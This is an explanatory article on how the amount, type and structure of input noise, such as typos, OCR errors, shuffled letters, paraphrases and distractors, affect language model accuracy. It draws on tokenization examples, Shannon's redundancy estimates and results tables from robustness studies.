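# How Input Noise Affects Language Models: Amount, Type and Structure

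## What input noise is and how a language model reads damaged text

A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, the text that should come next. Large language models power chat assistants and a growing share of the software that sorts email, summarises contracts and writes code, and much of the text they receive is damaged. Input noise is any change to a model's input text that leaves the intended task the same, such as a typing error in a question, a letter that a scanner misread, a stray symbol, a scrambled word or a passage about another subject. The clean input is the text before the noise was added, and a model's accuracy on it is the baseline. Retained accuracy is accuracy on noisy input divided by accuracy on clean input, so a model that answers 80% of clean questions correctly and 60% of noisy ones retains 75%. Researchers study these effects under the name robustness,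 which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the ability to answer accurately and to the point when the text contains such changes.

People mistype in search boxes and chat windows. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, confuses shapes that look alike, so that "rn" becomes "m", and speech-to-text software substitutes words that sound alike. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) treats these errors as routine for any deployed system. A program that gives a model an email thread, a web page and a scanned form together passes on the errors in all three, along with menus, signatures and footers irrelevant to the question. Some noise is deliberate. An examination website might put invisible characters in its problems so that a chatbot misreads them when students paste them in, and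 a fraudster might misspell a message to get it past an automated filter.

### Random, structured and adversarial noise

Testers measure the amount of noise by the noise rate, which is the share of units they alter. The unit may be a character, a word or a token (a piece of text as the model receives it), so a rate means little unless the tester specifies the unit. Two texts with the same noise rate can still differ greatly in how the noise was produced.

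In random noise, chance decides the position of the changes, their content, or both. A typical method gives each character in a text a 10% chance of being replaced by a random character from the keyboard. In adversarial noise, someone searches for the changes that do the most damage to a particular model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using randomly chosen token positions in Wikipedia passages. At each position, the HotFlip attack used the model's gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to each part of the input, to shortlist 50 replacement tokens. It then tried them and kept the one that raised the error most. The control put a random token at the same positions. The HotFlip tokens did more harm than the random ones in all six models, though these were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

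Adversarial and ordinary noise therefore call for different measurements. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the adversarial one as

AdvRobustness(*f*) = 1 − sup Risk(*a*, *f*),

where *f* is the model, *a* is an attack from some permitted family, and "sup" picks out the highest risk that any attack in the family achieves. The same work keeps a separate measure for how little the model's output shifts under small changes to its input. A good score for stability under everyday typos is no guarantee about the worst case.

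Structured noise follows a rule or carries meaning, and here the vocabulary becomes slippery, because "structured" covers three properties that need not go together.

Noise may be placed by a rule. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses "noise" in this sense, for symbols inserted after every character of a text. Tao and colleagues use the word more loosely, for keyboard slips, OCR confusions and swaps of neighbouring letters, where a rule limits what can replace a letter but the positions are still random.

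Noise can also be reversible by a rule, meaning that an exact procedure restores the clean text. For example, moving the first two letters of every four-letter word to the end turns "more" into "remo", and moving the last two letters back to the front restores it. A random scramble of the same four letters has no such procedure, because the letters could spell "more" or "Rome" and only the rest of the sentence can show which is correct.

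Finally, noise can be meaningful text. A distractor is a readable passage that is irrelevant to the question, such as a paragraph on shipping costs in front of a question about refunds. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) classes distraction by irrelevant information as noisy input, together with typos and misspellings, although a distractor may contain no errors.

If a tester replaces every fifth letter with a random one, the placement is regular, but no rule can recover the original letters. A symbol inserted after every letter is also regular, and anyone who spots the pattern can delete the symbols and recover the whole text. A distractor, which is a sensible but irrelevant sentence, can appear anywhere in the input by chance and still make sense. These kinds of noise probably affect a model differently, because it can skip a pattern, has to guess a missing letter,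 and may mistake a distractor for part of the task. The central question is when patterned noise does less harm than the same amount of random noise and when it does more, and answering it requires specifying the kind of pattern. Regularity is how fixed the placement of the noise is, and predictability is how well one can guess its content, which testers measure as entropy in bits.

### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

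A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. English text averages four to five characters per token, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). One of the tokenizers they used has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens.

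Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The method splits a large body of text into single bytes (for English, one byte per letter), merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats the merging step. The tokenizer stores the merges and applies them in the same order to every new text, so it always splits the same word the same way.

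A toy tokenizer with only four merges, n+o, i+s, is+e and no+ise, shows what a typo does. It starts with the five letters of "noise" and merges them into "no-i-s-e", then "no-is-e", then "no-ise", and finally the single token "noise". If a typist swaps two letters and writes "nosie", the merge n+o still works, but "i" no longer comes right before "s", so the other three merges can't apply and the word becomes the four tokens "no", "s", "i" and "e". The token-edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, is four for this single typo. A real tokenizer has far more merges and would probably find larger fragments in "nosie", but the word breaks for the same reason. Deleting a whole word disrupts tokenization less, as Tao and colleagues point out, because its tokens disappear and the neighbouring ones stay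 the same. Inserted symbols are especially disruptive. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, an invisible character after each letter turned "the" into six tokens.

Each token number maps to its own list of learned values, called an embedding, and a word's embedding need not resemble those of its fragments. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared "assignment" with its pieces "assign" and "ment" and found a cosine similarity of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

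Typos are usually not ruinous, although this account suggests they should be. Zheng and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's share of the damage by keeping every letter correct and changing only how the text was split into tokens. They gave three mid-sized models the questions from 20 benchmarks with one character per token, a form the models had not seen in training. Qwen-2.5 retained 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 79.4% and OLMo-2 62.0%, so the models had evidently learned a good deal about how their tokens are spelt. All three had extra training in following instructions. Versions without that training also seemed to understand the text, but they treated it as misspelt writing and continued in the same style, with replies that began "I aam glade tio hear". A good model can therefore largely overcome a broken token sequence if the letters are correct, but when letters are wrong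 or missing it needs something to restore them from.

### Redundancy: why some damage can be repaired

Language is predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured its predictability with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and is told the right answer after each mistake. In one passage, the player guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. In "THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT", the player missed the R and both Os of "ROOM", then got the M, the space and all of "WAS". Misses clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible.

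Shannon turned such results into an estimate of entropy, the average number of binary digits (bits) that each letter carries when one encodes the text as efficiently as possible. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely at every point, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. With some 100 preceding letters to go on, the real figure is nearer one bit. Redundancy is the part that the rest of the text already determines:

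redundancy = 1 − (actual entropy ÷ maximum entropy).

One bit out of 4.75 gives a redundancy of 79%. Shannon estimated roughly 75%, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives about 80%, which calculations with language models have confirmed. Scheibner and colleagues had language models play Shannon's game, and the results fell within his bounds. They also found that prediction kept improving slowly as the preceding text grew to around 10,000 characters. A long document therefore helps more than a single sentence in repairing a damaged word, at least while the document is mostly intact. As the noise rate rises, repair should become harder because more letters are lost and fewer clues remain for recovering them.

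Shannon's game also shows that a text can change a lot without losing information. He rewrote the passage with a dash in place of every letter that the player had guessed correctly. The new version differs from the original in 69% of its characters, but it contains the same information, because an identical player could use it to recover every letter. In his terms, the text had gone through a "reversible transducer". A noise rate measures only how much of a text has changed, so a high rate does not always mean that information has been lost.

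One bit per letter is only an average, however, and some characters carry much more. In the sentence "Each ticket costs $4_", where the last digit is missing, any of the ten digits makes good English. If all are equally likely, the digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and knowledge of the language can't supply them. The digit can be recovered only if the same information appears elsewhere, for example in a later line that puts three tickets at $135. A wrong digit is harder to notice than a missing digit or a misspelling such as "nosie", because $48 looks as normal as $45. Names, dates, doses and clause numbers share the problem to varying degrees, which is a reason to expect the same noise rate to do more damage to an invoice than to a short story.

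### From broken translations to scrambled news

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) ran the machine translation experiment that later work keeps returning to. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* tested systems that translated French, German and Czech talks into English. For natural noise, they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of language learners, and substituted one for each test word that had a recorded misspelling. For synthetic noise, they swapped two letters inside each word ("nosie"), replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"), or scrambled words partly or completely ("iones"). They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German results for three systems were as follows.

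| System | Clean | Letter swap | Keyboard typo | Full scramble | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Every kind of noise made the translations much worse. The results don't show that natural errors are milder than synthetic ones, because the natural errors affected only about 40% of the German words, while the keyboard typos and full scrambles affected every word. Belinkov and Bisk also gave a scrambled German sentence to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble, while the systems produced gibberish. This comparison involved only one person and one sentence.

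*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that adding artificial errors to the training text recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors. Later general-purpose models were still fragile. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found that even small changes to characters or words could lower the performance of BERT, RoBERTa and two other leading models of the period.

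Two years later, results were quite different. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled all the letters of every word in recent news reports and asked models to restore them. They chose recent news to avoid contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data and the model can recite the answers from memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 removed 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals. It could also answer questions from the scrambled reports, scoring 87.8% on a scale where 0% is performance on reports with random letters in place of the words and 100% is performance on clean reports. However, the scrambling left numerals unchanged, so the experiment did not test the kind of damage that redundancy cannot repair. In a second test, on dialogues, scrambling tended to reduce performance more on questions that required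 arithmetic than on others, even with the digits intact, and this was also true of GPT-4.

Strong models have since coped with heavy noise of other kinds, but unevenly. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character in a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, while a Qwen3 model's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Strength on clean text does not remove the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as openly downloadable models when the testers altered words or added context to the question, though padding around the prompt did it comparatively little harm.

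## Choosing the type of noise

To add noise to text, a tester has to decide which units to alter, what to do to them and where the errors should come from. The unit can be a character, a word, a token or a whole sentence. The operation can be deletion, insertion, replacement, a swap of two neighbours or a shuffle of many units. The errors can be real ones that somebody recorded, imitations of real ones, or uniform random changes, where every alternative is equally likely. Two studies that both report results for "typos" may differ in all three.

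The table applies the main types to one sentence: "The train to Leeds leaves from platform 6 at noon."

| Type of noise | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | character | The trin to Leeds leves from platfrm 6 at noon. |
| Inserted letters | character | The traxin to Leeds leabves from platform 6 at noon. |
| Swapped neighbours | character | The tarin to Leeds laeves from platform 6 at noon. |
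| Keyboard slips | character | The traim to Leeds leavrs from platform 6 at noon. |
| Uniform random characters | character | The tr%in to Leeds lea9es from pQatform 6 at noon. |
| Shuffled letters | character | hTe nitra to seeLd vaesle mrfo tfalmopr 6 at onno. |
| Random token | token | The train to Leeds leavesization platform 6 at noon. |
| Deleted words | word | The train Leeds leaves platform 6 noon. |
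| Random word | word | The train to Leeds butter from platform 6 at noon. |
| Shuffled words | word | The train to from platform leaves Leeds 6 at noon. |
| Synonym | word | The train to Leeds departs from platform 6 at noon. |
| Paraphrase | sentence | Catch the Leeds train at platform 6; it goes at noon. |
| Added sentence | sentence | The train to Leeds leaves from platform 6 at noon. The café sells soup. |

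A patient reader can still work out the platform number from every row. That would be impossible if random characters had replaced the 6, so some testers leave numerals unchanged.

Research groups usually write their own code for such changes, and small differences between versions make their results hard to compare. To address this, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides a standard catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families. It also reports how often each family preserves the meaning of a text, as judged by another language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The judge found the same meaning in every pair of original and changed texts it saw from the formatting and padding families, but in only 74% of pairs from the word family, which includes typos, dropped words and synonyms. *Brittlebench* tested only whether the text still contained everything needed for the answer, and 99.8% of the judged cases passed. Testers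 who damage words should run this second kind of check, because otherwise a fall in accuracy may come partly from questions that no longer have the same answer.

### Recorded, imitated and random errors

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Their program searched 320,000 pages for edits that replaced one word with another that differed by a single inserted, deleted or replaced character. The resulting dictionary, WikiTypo, has 9,370 English typos, 15,000 German ones and smaller or similar numbers for Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. To add noise to a sentence, the program replaces randomly chosen words with recorded misspellings, so that "I want to hear the album" becomes "I want to thear the album".

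The one-character rule excludes swaps such as "nosie", which count as two edits, and lets in some changes that are not typing slips. One French example changes "je veux" (I want) to "je veut", which is a grammatical mistake, although "veut" is a correctly spelt word. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) describes Wikipedia edits as a noisy source because many add or change information. It instead uses corrections from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and separates typos from changes of meaning with a simple classifier.

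A bigger problem is that collections of recorded errors cover only some words. WikiTypo has few misspelt names, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used simulated keyboard slips instead when they tested recognition of people, places and organisations. Even in the other tests, a setting of 20% with at most four words per sentence altered only 14% of the tokens in the English text. Belinkov and Bisk had earlier found the same limit with their recorded German errors.

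The nine models in the WikiTypo study had 0.2 to 13 billion parameters and lost 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points on average. Losses varied more by task than by model. The models lost 5.3 to 10.6 points when judging whether one English sentence follows from another, but less than one point on average across the languages when sorting requests to a voice assistant by intent. However, the sentence pairs were longer than the requests, and each contained about three times as many misspelt words. All nine models are now old, so the study's collection method will stay useful longer than its scores.

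Simulated errors can be added to any word at any rate, but they are only as realistic as the rules that generate them. A keyboard rule might replace "a" with "s" or "q", and a look-alike rule might replace it with "@". Uniform random replacement is as likely to change "a" to "%" or "7" as to "s".

### Lost letters and misplaced letters

*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a revised and retitled version of the paper on invisible characters, shows most clearly how much the choice of operation matters. It compared two ways of corrupting the words in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the typo condition, a program deleted an inner letter from each chosen word, then replaced a letter with a nearby key or a look-alike, swapped two adjacent letters and inserted a random one. "Train" might become "trin", then "tron",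 then "torn" and finally "torne". In the shuffle condition, the program put all the word's letters in random order. Both conditions spared numerals and words of one or two letters, and covered 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the remaining words.

Several of the models can either reply directly or reason at length first, a mode their makers call thinking. The table lists the two modes separately. The 61.6% and 81.5% given for Qwen3-30B in the paper's discussion are thinking scores, although they aren't labelled that way there. All entries are percentages of problems solved, and every model in the table solved between 93% and 97% of the clean problems.

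| Model | Mode | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, 100% | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | non-thinking | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | thinking | 61.6 | 2.7 | 81.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | non-thinking | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | thinking | 68.4 | 6.6 | 91.8 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | non-thinking | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | thinking | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
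| Llama-3.1-70B | non-thinking | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 |

Typos did more harm than shuffling in every row, although shuffled text looks far worse to a person. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the problems when every eligible word was an anagram, and 16.0% when every eligible word had four typos. A shuffled word keeps all its letters, so few English words match it. Typos remove some letters and add wrong ones, so "train" can become "torne", which looks more like "torn". Zhuo and colleagues also suspect that position encoding helps models handle shuffling, because nearby letters get similar position codes, but they did not test this directly.

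Thinking helped both Qwen3 models at the 30% level, by 13 to 18 points with typos and 6 to 10 with shuffling. When every word was shuffled, thinking lowered their scores, in Qwen3-235B's case from 71.6% to 58.0%. DeepSeek's thinking model still did better than its non-thinking one at that level.

The comparison puts typos at a disadvantage because each damaged word received four of them. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the operations one at a time, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, and none lowered accuracy by more than 40%. Applying all four together led to almost complete failure. Qwen3-30B lost 53 points in non-thinking mode when every word was shuffled, so a single typo per word is probably less harmful than a shuffle, while the four combined are worse.

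Insertion is mild, presumably because it keeps all the original letters in order. Deletion removes a letter without showing where it was. A model can often undo either by finding the nearest English word, but after four edits several words may be equally near, or the nearest one may be wrong. A test description such as "typos in 30% of words" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of edits per word.

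### When two measures disagree

The choice of measure can also change which noise looks worst. Chan and colleagues, whose adversarial edits were discussed in the previous section, tested six types of ordinary noise on four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They added noise to 300 Wikipedia passages at rates of 5, 30 and 50%. For most types, they altered each unit independently with that probability. For token shuffling, they shuffled the tokens within one continuous stretch covering that share of the passage.

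Output divergence measures how much the text the model writes after the noisy passage differs from what it writes after the clean one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a text is under the model, and higher values mean less probable text. The results below give both measures for the smallest GPT-2, whose negative log-likelihood on clean text was 3.92.

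| Noise | Unit of the rate | Divergence at 5 / 30 / 50% | Negative log-likelihood at 5 / 30 / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | character | 0.54 / 0.88 / 0.93 | 6.10 / 7.21 / 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | character | 0.51 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 5.91 / 7.19 / 6.96 |
| Random tokens | token | 0.18 / 0.58 / 0.67 | 4.81 / 8.57 / 10.24 |
| Random words | word | 0.21 / 0.57 / 0.66 | 4.67 / 7.38 / 8.56 |
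| Synonyms | word | 0.13 / 0.42 / 0.54 | 4.21 / 5.43 / 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | token | 0.11 / 0.39 / 0.51 | 4.37 / 6.02 / 6.93 |

At 5% noise, random characters have the largest effect on both output change and model surprise, followed by keyboard typos. At 30%, random characters still change the output most, but random tokens cause the most surprise by a wide margin.

Arithmetic probably explains part of this. If a token has four or five characters and each character has a 30% chance of changing, only about one token in five stays intact, so 30% character noise alters far more of the text than 30% token noise. But a random token comes from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so even a perfect predictor can do no better than one chance in 50,000, which adds ln 50,000, or about 10.8, to the negative log-likelihood of that token. A random character comes from a set of fewer than a hundred and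 need not add more than about 4.6. The negative log-likelihood therefore depends partly on the size of the set from which the tester draws the noise. For random characters, it even fell from 7.21 to 6.73 as the noise rose from 30% to 50%, although the output kept moving further from the clean version, so anyone looking at that number alone would wrongly conclude that the extra noise had helped.

The experiment is good evidence that the ranking of noise types depends on the measure used. It is weak evidence about how they would rank for a current assistant, because all six models are small, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and none of the models had to answer a question.

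### Does a change of wording do more harm than a typo?

Several studies report that models cope well with damaged spelling and badly with changes of wording or meaning. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested up to 17 kinds of small change on six tasks, with about 100 altered examples per kind and task. GPT-4o made the changes and people checked them. The models were three small fine-tuned ones and five large ones, among them GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, though only the large ones did the mathematics and instruction tasks. The score is

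U = (100 ÷ *N*) × Σ |*mᵢ* − *oᵢ*|,

where *N* is the number of examples, *oᵢ* is 1 if the model got the original right and 0 if it got it wrong, and *mᵢ* is the same for the altered version. A U of 10 means that the model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on a tenth of the examples. The table gives averages over the models.

| Change | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | School mathematics | Following instructions |
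|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singaporean English | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

(The paper also has a table of averages over all tasks, but some of its rows leave tasks out. Its spelling figure for GPT-4o, 3.0, is the mean of only three tasks, and all six give about 4.)

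Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent, natural changes do more damage than corrupted text. Their numbers fit this conclusion, but the changes they compare differ in size. A spelling edit alters a letter in a word, as in "evryone loves dogs", while a change of dialect can rewrite the whole sentence. Negation (adding "not") often changes the right answer, as it did in 53% of the sentiment examples and 49% of the pronoun examples. Under the definition used here, such a change creates a new question and is not input noise. U also counts improvements as instability, and the two reasoning models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary from run to run, so some of their flips would presumably occur on clean text too.

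Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tried to equalise the amounts of two types of noise. They tested agents, language models that work through a task in several steps, in 68 combinations of model, question set and prompting method. The first type of noise reworded the question by paraphrase or synonyms. The second changed its presentation by reordering sentences, turning them into a list or adding an irrelevant sentence. After matching the two types by edit distance, they compared how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question, whether or not the original answer was correct. Rewording changed the answer more often than changing the presentation did, by 19.69 percentage points, and it had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations.

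The size of this gap is doubtful. Without the Qwen models it falls to 11.10 points over 48 combinations, so the other 20, all with Qwen models, must average about 40 points. A small Qwen model also wrote the paraphrases, and another judged whether they preserved the question, so some paraphrases may have changed the problem. The gap was about zero for weak models and for hard mathematics. Zhang and Guo then tested a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 questions per combination instead of the earlier 20 to 50. In the combinations where they had predicted a clear gap, the gap was 1.08 points. The study also didn't test typos, so it has little bearing on whether rewording is worse than misspelling.

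A more direct comparison comes from computer security. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (2025) added noise to the threat reports that analysts use to trace attacks. It reports that, at a noise rate of 10%, random character insertions and deletions reduced performance by less than 5%, while a paraphrasing program reduced it much more. However, the program was meant to introduce subtly misleading context, so it also changed the reports' content.

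*Brittlebench* suggests the opposite. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the most harmful of the word-level changes, such as typos or altered spacing, lowered the scores of all eight models by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The most harmful paraphrase lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for seven of the models and by 5.7 points for GPT-5, which was set to minimal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 6.49 points from the word-level change and 0.38 from the paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by tidying up the wording.

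The results conflict less than they seem to, because *Brittlebench* measures lost accuracy while the other two large comparisons count changed answers or changed correctness. Many answers can change with little effect on overall accuracy. When Tran replaced words with commonly confused alternatives, about fifty answers to a set of science questions changed on every model, but accuracy hardly moved because the newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones. A faithful paraphrase could well change many individual answers and still reduce accuracy less than a few typos do. A rewording that alters the facts will usually reduce accuracy more than either, but it also changes the task. The general claim that wording matters more than spelling is therefore unsupported, and testing it would require equal amounts of rewording and misspelling, a check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning,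 and counts of both lost accuracy and changed answers.

### Matching the type to the purpose

Recorded errors are the best material for predicting how a service will perform for its users, preferably errors from that service's own logs. If the recorded errors don't include misspellings of important words, such as customers' names, simulated keyboard errors can supply them. For scanned documents, the simulation should replace letters with ones that look similar, rather than ones nearby on the keyboard.

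An experiment on the amount of noise works better with a single operation, such as replacing letters uniformly at random. This noise is unrealistic, but the tester can set its rate exactly without changing anything else. A mixture of edits, like the four-step typos of Zhuo and colleagues, is a useful stress test for models that all do well on mild noise, but the tester can't tell from a low score which kind of edit caused it.

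Deletion and shuffling work well together because both break up familiar tokens, but only deletion removes letters. Applying both to the same words helps to separate errors caused by unfamiliar tokens from errors caused by missing information. Paraphrases test whether people who ask for the same thing in different words get the same answer. A strong model should write the paraphrases, and a person should check at least a sample against the original answers. Testers concerned about attackers need adversarial noise instead.

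## Setting the amount of noise

After choosing a type of noise, a tester has to decide how much of it to add. Most papers state the amount as a percentage, but "10% noise" in two papers is comparable only if both count the same unit.

### What 10% means

If a program alters each character of a text with probability 0.1, the chance that all five letters of a five-letter word stay intact is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The program therefore damages about 41% of five-letter words, whereas a program that deletes each word with probability 0.1 removes about 10% of them. In general, a character rate of *e* damages a share 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ of *n*-letter words.

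| Character rate | 3-letter words damaged | 5-letter words damaged | 10-letter words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Long words are the most likely to be damaged, and they usually carry more of the meaning than "the" or "of". A tester can also use the formula to find the character rate that will damage a chosen share of words. For example, a rate of about 2.1% damages 10% of five-letter words.

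This arithmetic assumes that errors fall independently, but real ones often bunch together. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of historical newspapers and books with corrected versions of the same text. It measured the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the scan, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. It also measured the word error rate, which is the same calculation with words. The English scans averaged 9.9% for characters and 25.9% for words, where independent errors would give a word error rate of about 41%. The French scans averaged 5.2% and 19.0%, where independent errors would give about 23%. A smudge presumably spoils several letters of one word and leaves its neighbours alone, so simulated noise that places errors independently at a real scan's character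 error rate affects too many words.

Both error rates count insertions, so they can exceed 100%, as *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) points out. If the page reads "hello" and the software returns "hello world", six characters are inserted, including the space. Dividing by the five characters on the page gives a character error rate of 120%. A system can also do better than another on one rate and worse on the other. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) compared two ways of training text-recognition systems in 64 settings. In ten of them, the character error rate and a syllable- or word-level rate changed significantly in opposite directions.

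Studies of typos define the noise level in still other ways. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, add one typo for every ten words at their 10% level. If words average five letters, that is one typo for every fifty letters, and their top level of 70% is about one for every seven. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, make one change in each of 10% of the words, which is also about one for every fifty letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) instead counts the tokens with typos, from 1 to 16 per input, so the same setting affects a larger share of a short question than of a long document.

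Inserted spaces need yet another unit, the share of gaps between a word's letters that receive a space. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. "Cat" has two gaps and a five-letter word has four. At 10%, about a third of five-letter words are split, although every letter stays correct.

### Counting the damage in tokens

Because a language model reads tokens, a tester can also measure the amount of noise by token-edit distance, the number of token edits between the clean text and the noisy text. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) treats this as an extension of ordinary edit distance, in which "cat" is one edit from "cap" and two from "crab".

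*TokSuite* (2025) shows how several tokenizers handle the typo "doctro". The tokenizer for mBERT, a multilingual model, has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". If the typo appears in the sentence "The doctor left at noon" and every other word is one token, the distances are as follows.

| Version | Tokens | Distance | Distance ÷ clean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The / doctor / left / at / noon | 0 | 0 |
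| Word deleted | The / left / at / noon | 1 | 0.2 |
| Typo | The / doc / tro / left / at / noon | 2 | 0.4 |

The typo takes two steps because it replaces "doctor" with one token and inserts another after it. A second tokenizer, Comma, splits the correct word into "do" and "ctor" and the typo into "doc" and "tro", so the typo and the deletion both take two steps. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such errors.

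Tao and colleagues made the same measurement on ordinary text with five tokenizers. They replaced 10% of the characters at random or deleted 10% of the words, then divided the token-edit distance by the length of the clean text.

| Tokenizer | Word deletion | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
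| Byte-pair (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

Character noise disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at the same rate, with the ratio falling towards 4 at higher rates. The paper describes this as the effect of a single character substitution, but a text has several times as many characters as words, so character noise makes more edits at the same rate. A single character edit disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a single word deletion disturbed 1.0 to 1.7, a gap of roughly two or three times. The rest of the ratio comes from the larger number of edits.

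### A curve for the loss of quality

In their main experiment, Tao and colleagues measured how quality falls as noise increases. They used random character replacement, word deletion, keyboard slips and OCR confusions at 13 levels, from 0 to 50% of the characters or words. They tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sentence-embedding models, with 23 to 335 million parameters. A sentence-embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use such models to match queries with documents.

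For the embedding models, the main test was STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A model's quality is the rank correlation between its own similarity scores and the human ratings. The team fitted the results with the curve

quality(*e*) ÷ quality(0) = *A* exp(−*ke*) + (1 − *A*),

where *e* is the noise rate and the left side is the share of clean quality that remains. The decay rate *k* sets how fast quality falls, and 1 − *A* is a floor that no amount of noise removes. For all nine embedding models *A* was about 1, so there was no floor and the share retained is simply exp(−*ke*).

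Under word deletion, *k* was close to 1.5 for every model, so at a rate of 10% the curve gives exp(−0.15), or 86%. Under character noise, *k* ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At the same rate, the curve gives exp(−0.568), or 57%, for the most robust model and exp(−0.870), or 42%, for the least robust. The scores measured at 10% were higher than the curve predicts, at 87 to 89% for word deletion and 51 to 63% for character noise. The curve summarizes the whole range of noise levels, so a tester who needs the score at one level is better off measuring it there.

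Quality falls to half at a noise rate of ln 2 ÷ *k*, found by setting exp(−*ke*) to one half. For the embedding models, this is about 46% of words or 8 to 12% of characters. Testers can use this rate to compare noise types, or to compare old test questions with new ones when they suspect contamination.

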